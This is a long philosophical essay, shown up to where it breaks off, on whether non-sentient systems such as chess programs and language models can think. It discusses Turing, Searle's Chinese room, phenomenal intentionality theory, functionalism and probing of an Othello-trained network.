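# Whether systems that do not feel can think or anticipate outcomes

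## What the question asks

Someone watching a chess program play might say that it "saw that it would lose its queen". People say the same of a human player and mean it literally. Philosophers have argued since the first electronic computers over whether such a sentence can be just as literally true of a machine, or is only a manner of speaking, like "the river wants to reach the sea". This report asks the hardest version of that question, which is whether a system with no experience of any kind can think, reason, work out a solution or expect a future.

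How the chess program works is not in dispute. A conventional program stores where the pieces stand and generates the legal moves, the replies to each move and the replies to those, down to some depth. It then scores each resulting position. Suppose that the opponent takes the queen in every line, and that the program plays the move with the least bad score. An engineer can print out the whole search. People disagree about whether these facts, or richer facts of the same sort, are enough to make the sentence true and, if they are not, what is missing.

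### What the sentence ascribes to the program

"Saw that it would lose its queen" ascribes a propositional attitude, a state such as believing that something is so, or wanting or intending it to be so. The words after "that" give the content of the state. The same content can go with different attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* gives the example of a man who may believe or fear that he will soon be bald. Two contents can also differ even when they concern the same thing. A player may see that she will lose her queen without seeing that she will lose the piece her grandfather carved, even though the queen is that piece. So a state of the program that has to do with the queen would qualify only if it presented the loss in one way rather than another.

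Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The word is awkward because it covers beliefs and hopes as well as intentions to act. A thought can be about something that does not exist or has not happened, as when a chess player foresees losing her queen while it is still on the board. This is connected to the fact that beliefs can be false and intentions can fail. One way to describe what a state is about is to say what would make it true or fulfil it.

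Ink on a page is about things only because people write and read it. This is derived intentionality, the aboutness a thing gets from its makers or users. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in itself. A sceptic about machine thought can accept that the numbers in a chess program are about chess in the derived sense, but deny that they would be about anything without the people who wrote the program and use it.

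A representation is an internal state that the system uses to stand for something and that can be wrong about it. Engineers often apply the word to any internal pattern that correlates with an input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a stricter usage common in philosophy and cognitive science, in which the state must reliably carry information about some feature and that information must help guide what the system does next. They add that a theory of representation must allow for error. In their example, flies and the occasional bee trigger the same neural state in a frog, and the theory must explain why that state means "fly" and is sometimes mistaken, rather than "fly or bee" and always right. The usual answer appeals to the state's function, which is what it is supposed to detect. Evolution, learning or a designer's intentions might determine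 that function.

The chess program's record of the board passes this test fairly easily. The record changes as the board changes, and the search uses it. If a bug leaves a captured knight in the record, the record is wrong and the program plays worse. But representing the board is not enough for having beliefs about it, and the programmer decided what the record is for. So it remains open whether anything in the program is about the board except through the programmer's intentions.

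### Consciousness and sentience

Consciousness here means having experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Philosophers call this "phenomenal consciousness". There is something it is like to see red or hear a crash, and presumably nothing it is like for a leaf to fall from a branch. Sentience is narrower. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but a being might see colours and hear tones without finding any of them pleasant or unpleasant, and it would then be conscious but not sentient. Every sentient being is conscious, since feeling pain or pleasure is already an experience.

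The difference matters because some arguments against machine thought depend on a lack of consciousness and others on a lack of sentience. According to phenomenal intentionality theory, all original intentionality is, or comes from, conscious experience, which gives no reason to deny thought to the being with neutral colours and tones. Another argument is that nothing can hope or dread unless things can go well or badly for it from its own point of view. If so, that being cannot hope or dread, though it may still be able to think. Supposing that a machine lacks sentience is therefore not enough for an argument that depends on consciousness. The machine must have no experience at all, which means it also lacks sentience.

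In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers distinguished two concepts of mind that recur throughout the debate. The psychological concept defines a mental state by the part it plays in producing behaviour, while the phenomenal concept defines it by how it feels. Many everyday words cover both. "Pain", for example, can mean the state that makes people pull their hands away from stoves or the feeling of being hurt. If "saw that it would lose its queen" is a psychological description, the chess program needs a state with the right causes and effects. If it is a phenomenal description, the program needs a state that feels a certain way, and search alone is not enough to provide one.

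Ned Block drew a related distinction between two senses of "conscious". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, a state is access conscious when its content is freely available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. It is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Block holds that access is neither conceptually necessary nor conceptually sufficient for experience. On this view, it is conceptually possible for a machine to have its information available for every purpose and still have no experience.

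Daniel Dennett and Georges Rey doubt that there is a separate phenomenal sense of consciousness. Michael Tye accepts the separate notion but holds that a conscious visual experience just is a certain kind of visual state that is ready to affect belief. If something like Tye's view is right, fewer possible machines may think without experience than it seems, because a machine with enough of the right kind of access would have experience.

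### Jefferson's demand and Turing's answer

The modern dispute goes back to 1949. On 9 June Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon and professor at Manchester, gave a lecture in London on the brain and the new computing machines. The introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a recorded discussion in which he took part, quotes his remark that on hearing "that wireless valves think, we may despair of language". What he demanded of a machine was mostly sentience. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, sums up the demand as writing a sonnet and feeling its significance. In the passage that Alan Turing later quoted, Jefferson wanted the sonnet written "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and went on to list pleasure at success, grief, and misery over mistakes.

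The philosopher Dorothy Emmet raised a less specific objection at a Manchester seminar on 27 October. According to the rough notes that survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, she said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied with the example of a sum on a blackboard. He said that he may work towards the solution consciously while the neural mechanism operates unconsciously, and that the two should be kept separate. The notes are terse, but he seems to have meant that a method of reasoning is distinct from the machinery that carries it out, so the fact that the machinery is unconscious does not show that no reasoning is going on. That is a fair point, but somebody in his example is conscious of the method, and Emmet could have answered that nobody is conscious of the method when a machine carries it out.

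Turing gave his full answer the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to settle it by looking at how people use the words, since a Gallup poll would then decide the matter. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", though he expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

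Turing replied to Jefferson that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to be that man. This view is solipsism, which people avoid by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination in which the machine defends its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss the machine as an easy contrivance if it could keep giving answers like these. He allowed that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think that the mystery had to be solved before we could answer whether machines think.

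Turing's reply works against anyone who demands certainty about other minds. It is weaker against the claim that thinking consists partly in feeling, because it replaces the question of what thinking is with the question of how anyone could tell. Someone who holds that claim can still have good grounds for crediting other people with feelings, since they have the same kind of body and history as she does. Those grounds do not apply to a machine, even one that talks well about sonnets.

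A brief passage in the same paper is more relevant. Turing wrote that if a machine were solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, one would be tempted to call the equation part of the machine's subject matter. He added that the phrase "subject matter" does seem to mean something here, "at least to the people who deal with it". That qualification marks the difference between derived and original intentionality, which Turing did not develop further.

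### Possible machines, present machines and useful talk

Turing was careful to ask about imaginable computers, not the ones that existed at the time. Three questions are easily confused: whether any non-sentient system could think, whether present systems do, and whether it is useful to talk as if they do.

A person may believe that a machine without feelings could reason, and also that today's systems mostly repeat patterns from their training data. Evidence about present systems, such as a failure on a slightly altered puzzle, bears on those systems but not on whether such a machine is possible. A proof that thought requires experience, however, would show that no non-conscious machine can think, however well it plays chess. A person can also deny that present machines think and still talk every day as if they do, for convenience, as people do with thermostats.

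In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) shows how these questions get confused with one another. He sets out three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes Turing's test can think; current language models pass it; and current language models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think. He argues that what intelligence is matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent, because the social and moral trouble comes from taking its output at face value. That may well be the right priority for a regulator or a teacher, but it leaves open whether the people who take the system to be intelligent are right.

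All three questions assume, for the sake of argument, that the system is not sentient, though no one has proved this of any existing system. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of these researchers think that consciousness depends on living, metabolising bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious, but that current models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states, or a "global workspace" that pools information from different parts of a system. Engineers might add those features later. In a survey of US adults that Millière and Buckner cite, however, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Readers who share that view can still ask what would follow if it were false.

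### How language models and language agents work

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units joined by numerical weights, that engineers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given "To be or not to", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers, which successive layers revise using the surrounding text. These patterns of numbers, called activations, are the internal states in which researchers look for representations. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Training on trillions of words yields a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers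 train it further on sample answers and human rankings of answers. They also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each written token goes back in as input, so the text can carry results from one step to the next. A language agent combines such a model with memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop in which the model's output triggers an action and the result comes back as new text. The loop lets the system pursue a task over many steps.

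The engineering description alone does not settle whether a language model can reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. They argue that this conclusion overlooks the later training and mistakes the goal that shaped the network for a full account of what the finished network does. Rapaport makes a similar point about brains, which at bottom fire neurons, though almost everyone agrees that people mean things by what they say. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* says of AI systems, "They do not think; they compute", but this assumes that no computing is thinking, which the two sides dispute. These arguments do not show that language models do reason.

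### Four positions

Some philosophers hold that thought requires consciousness, so the sentence about the queen is strictly false of any machine without experience. John Searle is the best known of those who tie meaning to the conscious mind. His Chinese room thought experiment describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the questions. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, so for them the sentence is true if the program has a state with the same role that seeing a loss has in a player. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best rational sense of its behaviour. For them the sentence is true if the best way to understand how the program plays is to treat it as a player who sees threats and wants to keep its queen. A fourth group has reasons unrelated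 to feeling for denying that the machine thinks. They hold that it does not act for reasons, is not subject to norms of correctness, or does not mean anything by its symbols, and that giving it experiences would not by itself change this.

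## The view that thought requires consciousness

The best-known argument for this view, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), hardly mentions experience. Searle set out to refute what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to using computers to test theories about the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

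### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first by shape alone, and a third, with rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". In time his answers read just like a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. He understands the English stories but nothing of the Chinese.

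Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he runs the program without understanding and a computer running it has nothing he lacks. He says the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". There are rules for handling them, but they mean nothing to the person or machine following the rules.

Searle's argument does not depend on the details of Schank's program, so it also applies to a language model. A person could in principle do the model's multiplications and additions on paper. If the model had a hundred billion weights and each multiplication took ten seconds, a single token would take her about 30,000 years. Speed is not part of Searle's argument, but a reader who imagines a man leafing through a rulebook is imagining something very unlike the process in question, which is a reason to trust the resulting intuition a little less.

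One reply to Searle, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Someone might say that the man then contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbol follows which. He adds that if suitable input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, because digestion can be described as information processing.

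Searle's answer assumes that a system inside a man cannot understand anything the man does not, which defenders of the systems reply deny. They can say that the memorised program is a second understander that shares the man's brain, and that asking him in English whether he knows Chinese tests only the first. Searle thinks this is absurd, and points out that the only evidence for a second understander is the quality of the answers, which is the evidence in dispute. Each side accuses the other of assuming its conclusion, and both have some justification.

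The robot reply is that the program would understand if it ran inside a robot with a camera and limbs, because its symbols would then have causal links to hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he returns move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He adds that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough. This is a fair objection to strong AI as he defined it. It is weaker against someone who never thought the program alone was enough, and who holds that a symbol is about hamburgers because of its connection to them, whether or not the person inside the robot knows of that connection.

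Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining that the man operates a set of water pipes instead, with one valve for each synapse. The pipes produce the right answers, but Searle finds no understanding in the man or the pipes. He says a simulated rainstorm does not leave anyone wet. Critics can point out that a simulated calculation is a calculation, and that the dispute is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

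One objection to Searle, similar to one of Turing's arguments, is that we credit other people with understanding only because of how they behave. Searle answers that the issue is what we attribute to them, not how we know they have it. His answer does not show that the understanding we attribute to them involves experience.

Searle's Chinese room argument is directed only at the claim that a system can think solely because it runs the right program. He says that a machine can obviously think, because human beings are machines that do. He allows that an artificial nervous system might think, and that Martians with a different chemistry might. He even allows that a digital computer could think, if the term covers anything that runs a program, since brains run programs too. He thinks understanding depends on causal powers like the brain's, just as photosynthesis depends on those of chlorophyll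 or something that does the same job.

The man in Searle's Chinese room is conscious, yet he does not understand Chinese. So the thought experiment cannot show that consciousness is enough for understanding, and it does not show that consciousness is necessary either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, someone who rejects Searle's further account of how the two are linked might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness.

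### Original and derived intentionality

Searle argued that people talk as if machines understand because tools are extensions of our purposes, and we attribute our own intentionality to them. We say, for example, that an automatic door "knows" when to open. In his view, whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program it and use it. Searle thought that a science of the mind needed this distinction between original and derived intentionality. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that if this were literally true, minds would be everywhere, and a theory that implies this cannot explain how people differ from thermostats.

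Daniel Dennett replied in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that human intentionality is derived too. Suppose a woman who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to protect the capsule in which she will hibernate. She cannot foresee everything the robot will meet, so it will have to find energy, avoid dangers and change its plans without her. By Searle's standard, the robot's states are about energy and danger only because of her purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described all organisms, including people, as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because it exists to preserve something else, then human intentionality is derived in the same way, and its source is natural selection.

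Searle's side can answer that natural selection is unlike a writer. A writer gives ink its meaning by meaning something herself, whereas natural selection does not mean anything and so has no meaning to pass on. Dennett agrees that selection has no mind, but he takes this as confirmation that a mindless process can produce aboutness. If it can, it is hard to say why building and training a machine could not produce it too.

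Dennett's reply faces a difficulty, however, because what natural selection favoured often does not settle what a state is about. The frog's neural state, for example, might mean "fly" or "fly or bee". Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about what it means, and he accepts the same for human thoughts. Many people find that hard to believe about their own thoughts. A chess player who foresees losing her queen seems to know exactly what she is thinking of, without considering how her species evolved. Those who think consciousness is the source of intentionality start from this apparent difference between her and the frog.

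### The connection principle

Searle wrote in 1979 that he believed only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional states, but that he did not know how to demonstrate it. He offered an argument in a 1990 article and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), calling it the connection principle. Kriegel, in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?* (2003), finds in it both the claim that a being has intentional states only if it could have conscious ones and the claim that every unconscious intentional state could itself become conscious. The second claim implies the first, and the first is enough to rule out intentional states in a machine with no capacity for experience.

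The argument depends on aspectual shape, Searle's term for the particular way in which a thought presents its object. A man who has never heard of chemistry may want water without wanting H2O, although water is H2O. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
2. Some intentional states are unconscious, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France.
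3. While a state is unconscious, the only facts about it are facts that an outside observer could record, such as which neurons fire, what causes them to fire and what behaviour results.
4. No facts of that kind give a state its aspectual shape. They cannot make it a desire for water as opposed to a desire for H2O.
5. A conscious state has its aspectual shape in itself, and an unconscious state can get one only from the conscious state that it could become.
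6. So every intentional state either is conscious or could become conscious, and a being that could never be conscious has no intentional states.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Kriegel calls the corresponding step in his own reconstruction the "most tendentious" one. Searle's example seems to count against it. The man who wants water but not H2O will reach for a glass labelled "water" and not for a flask labelled "H2O", and he will not conclude that he wants something containing hydrogen. An observer could record all of this, and it distinguishes the two desires fairly well. Searle can reply that the man's use of the labels also needs interpreting, which raises the same doubt about what he means by "water". But the argument then depends on cases where no behaviour could distinguish two contents, and water is not obviously such a case.

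Kriegel also notes that Searle does not explain how a conscious thought gets its aspectual shape. If some subtle natural relation between the brain and the object provides it, an unconscious state could stand in the same relation, and so, one might add, could a state of a machine. Searle can hardly accept the alternative, that something outside nature provides it, because he treats the mind as a biological product of the brain. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, say more bluntly that Searle's only argument is that he cannot think of anything else that would distinguish original intentionality from the fake kind, and that he has given no reason why consciousness, rather than relative humidity, should make the difference.

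The phrase "could become conscious" is also ambiguous. Kriegel observes that in the widest sense of "could", even an amoeba could arguably be conscious. If that sense were enough, the principle would not exclude anything, including chess programs. He suggests reading "could" as possible under the actual laws of psychology. That reading works for people, but applying it to a machine requires knowing whether the machine has a psychology at all, which the argument was supposed to settle.

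Fodor and Lepore find a problem even in the human case. When someone has a word on the tip of her tongue, her guesses tend to have the right first letter and number of syllables, so an unconscious state that stands for the word is presumably influencing them. Once she remembers the word, that state affects her speech and behaviour quite differently. If a mental state's effects determine what kind of state it is, the conscious state may be a different state, in which case the unconscious one could never have been conscious. They admit that this objection is technical.

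Fodor and Lepore's criticism of Searle also gives little support to the idea that a machine without experience could think. They use the term "intentional zombie" for a creature that has intentional states but could never have conscious ones, and they agree that such a creature is plausibly impossible. They say cognitive science does not depend on intentional zombies, since the unconscious states it describes belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. A thinking machine without experience would be an intentional zombie, so Fodor and Lepore do not dispute the part of Searle's principle that is most relevant here.

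Another objection concerns explanation. An unconscious desire for water is supposed to explain why someone walks to the tap. Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle cannot allow this, because he denies that the objective facts have any aspectual shape, and those are the only facts while the desire is unconscious. *Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) contains a similar argument. For processes that could never become conscious, Searle was willing to give up mental explanation entirely. A plant does not turn its leaves to the sun because it wants light. A hormone makes the stem bend, and plants that bend this way survive more often. Searle would use the same two steps to explain much of what psychologists call unconscious processing, and everything a computer does. He later relied on this view of computers when he reviewed Nick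 Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

This strategy has some merit. Kriegel describes a fish that detects a whale and flees. There may be no fact about whether the fish's brain state is about a whale or about the connected parts of a whale, yet the information the state carries explains why the fish flees. If so, a chess program's record of the board could explain its moves even if the program has no beliefs. People can find it useful to talk about a machine's internal information without accepting that the machine thinks.

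### Phenomenal intentionality theory

Later philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Brian Loar, Galen Strawson, Angela Mendelovici and Kriegel, took up the idea without relying on the connection principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes versions of the theory by strength. Many philosophers accept the weak version, which holds that some intentional states consist in conscious experience. Most proponents of the theory endorse the moderate version, which adds that all other intentional states depend at least partly on these. Mendelovici and David Pitt defend the strong version, which holds that all intentional states consist in conscious experience.

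The moderate version covers only the intentional states that actually exist. Its holders can allow that possible beings very unlike us might think without experience, just as a biologist who says that all life depends on carbon can allow that other life is possible. The moderate version therefore does not rule out an unconscious thinking machine. Ruling one out requires the stronger claim that only experience could make a state be about something.

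Supporters of the theory begin with perception. Horgan and Tienson describe seeing a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. The red appears as the colour of an object at a certain distance and direction. The experience is about a red thing without anyone having to interpret it, and it is hard to imagine someone having that experience without anything appearing red to them. By contrast, a number in a camera's memory may rise and fall with red light and control the shutter, but one can still ask why it should be about red, or about anything. Woodward's "Real Problem" for rival theories is that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. Opponents can answer that this seems to be a problem only to someone who already thinks that aboutness is more than causes and effects of the right kind.

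Loar and others add the case of a brain in a vat. A computer feeds it the same signals that a normal brain receives from its body, and it seems to the brain that it is lying on a beach. Most people would say that the brain falsely believes this. If so, its thoughts have definite content without the usual links to beaches, and the obvious thing it shares with a person who is really on a beach is experience. But the two also have the same pattern of brain activity, and a functionalist can say that the activity matters. Robert Wilson objects that only people who already favour theories that tie thought to experience have firm intuitions about the vat.

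The most ambitious argument is about indeterminacy and goes back to an example of W. V. Quine's. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". But anyone who sees or points at a rabbit also sees or points at undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs still joined to the body. To tell the two meanings apart, the linguist might point to two parts of one rabbit and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" To ask that, he must first know which of the speakers' words means "the same". If he translates that word as "belongs with" instead, every answer fits "undetached rabbit part" as well as it fits "rabbit".

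The argument extends this from words to thoughts. A woman thinks there is a rabbit in the garden. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are equally causes of her brain state, and her behaviour fits both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a Martian who knows every physical fact about Earth but could not tell which of the two she has in mind. Yet she is thinking about a rabbit, so something other than those physical facts must determine what she is thinking. The theory's holders say it is experience, because thinking about a rabbit is a different experience from thinking about undetached rabbit parts.

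The linguist would be no better placed to interpret a language model. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that occurs whenever a text mentions rabbits. The pattern also occurs whenever a text mentions something with undetached rabbit parts, so it doesn't show which the model means. The researcher can ask the model, but its reply is more words, and the reinterpretation of "the same" works on them too. If the model has no experience, nothing else can settle which it means.

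Saul Kripke's example about arithmetic bears more directly on whether machines work things out. In the encyclopedia's version, "quus" is an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57, its record fits both operations. Its circuits may not settle which one it performs, even if they would give 125 for 68 and 57, because every calculator wears out, runs out of digits and makes some mistakes. To decide which outputs are mistakes, an engineer appeals to what the designers meant the calculator to do, so the aboutness of its states looks derived after all.

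Both examples count against machines only if experience can do what physical facts cannot, and that requires a kind of experience specific to thinking, which philosophers call cognitive phenomenology. Its defenders point out that a French speaker and someone who speaks only English have different experiences when they hear the same news in French, and the difference seems to lie in understanding. Horgan and Tienson suggest that a reader who switches between the two meanings of "Visiting relatives can be boring" (making visits or receiving them) will notice a change in what it is like to think them. Critics attribute such differences to mental images, inner speech and feelings. Wilson reports thinking twice that George Bush was President, once with images of a speech and once with nothing of the sort. If he is right, thoughts with the same content can feel different. This would rule out the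 claim that each thought has one distinctive experience, but not the weaker claim that several kinds of experience can fix the same content.

These disputes are hard to settle because both sides rely on introspection and report different things. The rabbit example is particularly demanding because it requires a felt difference between thinking of a rabbit and thinking of its undetached parts, and few people who have not read Quine have tried to think the second thought.

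The argument also implies that some facts about the mind are not fixed by physical facts, since its premises are that a thought has definite content and that the physical facts together do not fix that content. Adam Pautz, who accepts that consciousness comes first, objects to the argument for this reason. Anyone who thinks that the mind is physical has to reject one of the premises. They may say that the physical facts do determine that a thought is about rabbits, in some way nobody has yet explained, but then the same might be true of a machine. Or they may agree with Quine and Dennett that human thoughts are indeterminate too, in which case indeterminacy cannot be what keeps machines from thinking.

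Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a machine's states lack fully definite content, not that they have no content. "The program saw that it would lose its queen" might be true in a rough sense even if there is no fact about whether it foresaw losing a queen or losing undetached queen parts. People can follow a chess game without making that distinction. A supporter of the theory would need a further argument to show that a state with such loose content is not a thought.

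### Unconscious beliefs and machines without experience

Human beliefs also pose a problem for the theory. At any moment a person believes thousands of things that she is not thinking about, and these beliefs do not seem to involve any experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to this problem. Its entry, revised in May 2026, does not discuss AI, so what each response implies for machines must be inferred from what its proponents say about people.

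Searle holds that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have a conscious thought. A sleeping person believes that Paris is in France because she would consciously think so if the question came up. On this account, a machine that could never be conscious has no beliefs, because it has no such dispositions. A machine that has experiences when it runs could have beliefs even while switched off. Christopher Peacocke challenges this account with the case of a man who consistently has the conscious thought that women and men are equals but treats women as inferior. Many people would say that he has sexist beliefs he does not acknowledge. If they are right, behaviour can count for more than conscious thoughts in determining what someone believes, which helps the case for ascribing beliefs to machines.

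Horgan, Tienson and Loar hold that unconscious states can get their content from their connections to a person's conscious ones. On this view, an unconscious belief is about grass because of how it is linked to experiences of grass and conscious thoughts about it. A machine without experience has no conscious states of its own to link its other states to. But a language model's states are linked to the conscious states of the people who wrote its training text and those who interpret its output. If these links count, the model's states are about things in the way that ink on a page is, but if only links within one mind count, they are not about anything.

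Kriegel's later view is that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts about the world, including everyone's experiences. The interpreter's own experience makes the content possible, and nothing in the account obviously requires the creature being interpreted to be conscious. So if the ideal interpreter would ascribe beliefs to an unconscious chess program, the program has beliefs in the same derived sense as a sleeping person does. Pautz's version is stricter. He holds that a person's sensory experiences and their causal roles determine what it is rational for her to believe, which in turn helps to determine what she does believe. A machine with no sensory experiences would lack the basis for belief that this account requires.

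The remaining option is to deny that unconscious beliefs are contentful states at all. Strawson writes, "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state." In his view, having a belief is only being disposed to have certain conscious thoughts. This implies that neither an unconscious machine nor a person in dreamless sleep has any thoughts, though the person will have some when she wakes. Mendelovici also denies that unconscious beliefs are strictly intentional, but she accepts a separate category of derived representation that covers much of what people ordinarily call belief.

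With this last option, much of the disagreement about machines becomes a disagreement about words. Mendelovici, like Horgan and Tienson in their work with George Graham, stresses that both sides accept that unconscious states have causes and effects, keep track of things in the world, and can usefully be treated as if they represented something. Strawson holds in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)* that beings without experience are never aware of anything and so are never in intentional states, but he allows that they may contain representations. He also says that what philosophers "really disagree about is the best way to put things". A functionalist could accept nearly everything Strawson says about a machine without experience and still call what goes on inside it thinking.

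## The view that thought is a matter of what internal states do

Functionalists are willing to say that a machine can think because they define beliefs by what they do, much as an engineer defines a valve. A one-way valve can be made of brass or heart muscle, as long as it lets fluid through in only one direction. A chess player's belief that her queen is under attack is whatever state normally results from seeing the attack and, combined with her wish to keep the queen, leads her to move it. On this view, if a state in a machine has those causes and effects, the machine has that belief.

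The main versions of functionalism do not make a machine's ability to think depend on whether it feels, but they differ on how closely it must match a person. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare several of them in *AI Wellbeing*. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam identified mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine that describes how a creature's mind works. David Lewis started from commonplaces that everyone accepts about belief and desire, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, and took beliefs and desires to be whatever states make those commonplaces true. Both versions allow that machines could think. Psychofunctionalists, however, take the role of belief from the scientific psychology of human beings. A machine that handles information very differently from a human brain may not have any state with that role, a restriction that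 critics call chauvinism.

Recent writers on AI use Jerry Fodor's version most. He held that a psychological theory ascribes beliefs and desires if it ascribes states that have causal powers, that have contents which can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled, and that largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. On this view, believing that the queen is under attack means having an internal state that has that content and does what beliefs do.

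None of these conditions refers to experience, but a conventional chess program still does not clearly meet the third. Its record of the board can be wrong and affects its moves, but the program uses that record for little besides searching for a move. A person who believes that her queen is under attack can also mention it to a friend, regret her last move or decide to resign.

### The philosophical zombie

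In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers popularized the philosophical zombie, an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Suppose a chess player has such a twin. The twin frowns at the board, says "my queen is in trouble", and after a minute finds a bishop move that blocks the attack. Each step has the same physical causes as it would in the player. If a state is a belief or an inference solely because of what it does, the twin believes that her queen is in trouble and works out how to save it, even though she experiences nothing.

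Chalmers used zombies to argue that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts. Here they only show what functionalism about belief implies, not that it is true. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality theory will say that the twin makes the right noises and moves but thinks nothing. Some functionalists also reject the example, because they think experience too is a matter of what internal states do, so a being that duplicated all of the player's states would have her experiences. Even they can allow thought without experience in a simpler system, one with states that function as beliefs but none that function as experiences.

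Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, people could plausibly come to know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. That seems right, but it does not show that there could be beliefs without consciousness. A child can know that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is hydrogen in it, and it does not follow that there could be water without hydrogen. The alien case does count against the claim that consciousness is part of what people plainly mean by "belief".

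### A network trained on Othello moves

Fodor's first condition requires a state to have content, so functionalists must explain where that content comes from if it does not come from experience. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic accounts of content. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues built in 2023.

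Two people play Othello with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can therefore alter several squares, and a disc may change colour many times in a game. Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without giving it the rules or a board. There are far too many possible games to memorise, yet the network learned to give high probabilities to legal next moves.

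On an informational account, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske held that a state carries information about a thing only if the thing's probability, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Others require only that the state make the thing more probable. Li and colleagues tested for information with probes, which are separate, simpler programs trained to predict some fact from a network's activations alone. Their probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This easily satisfies the weaker definition, but so would a bare copy of the list of moves, because the moves and the rules together determine the whole board. A powerful enough probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from such a list.

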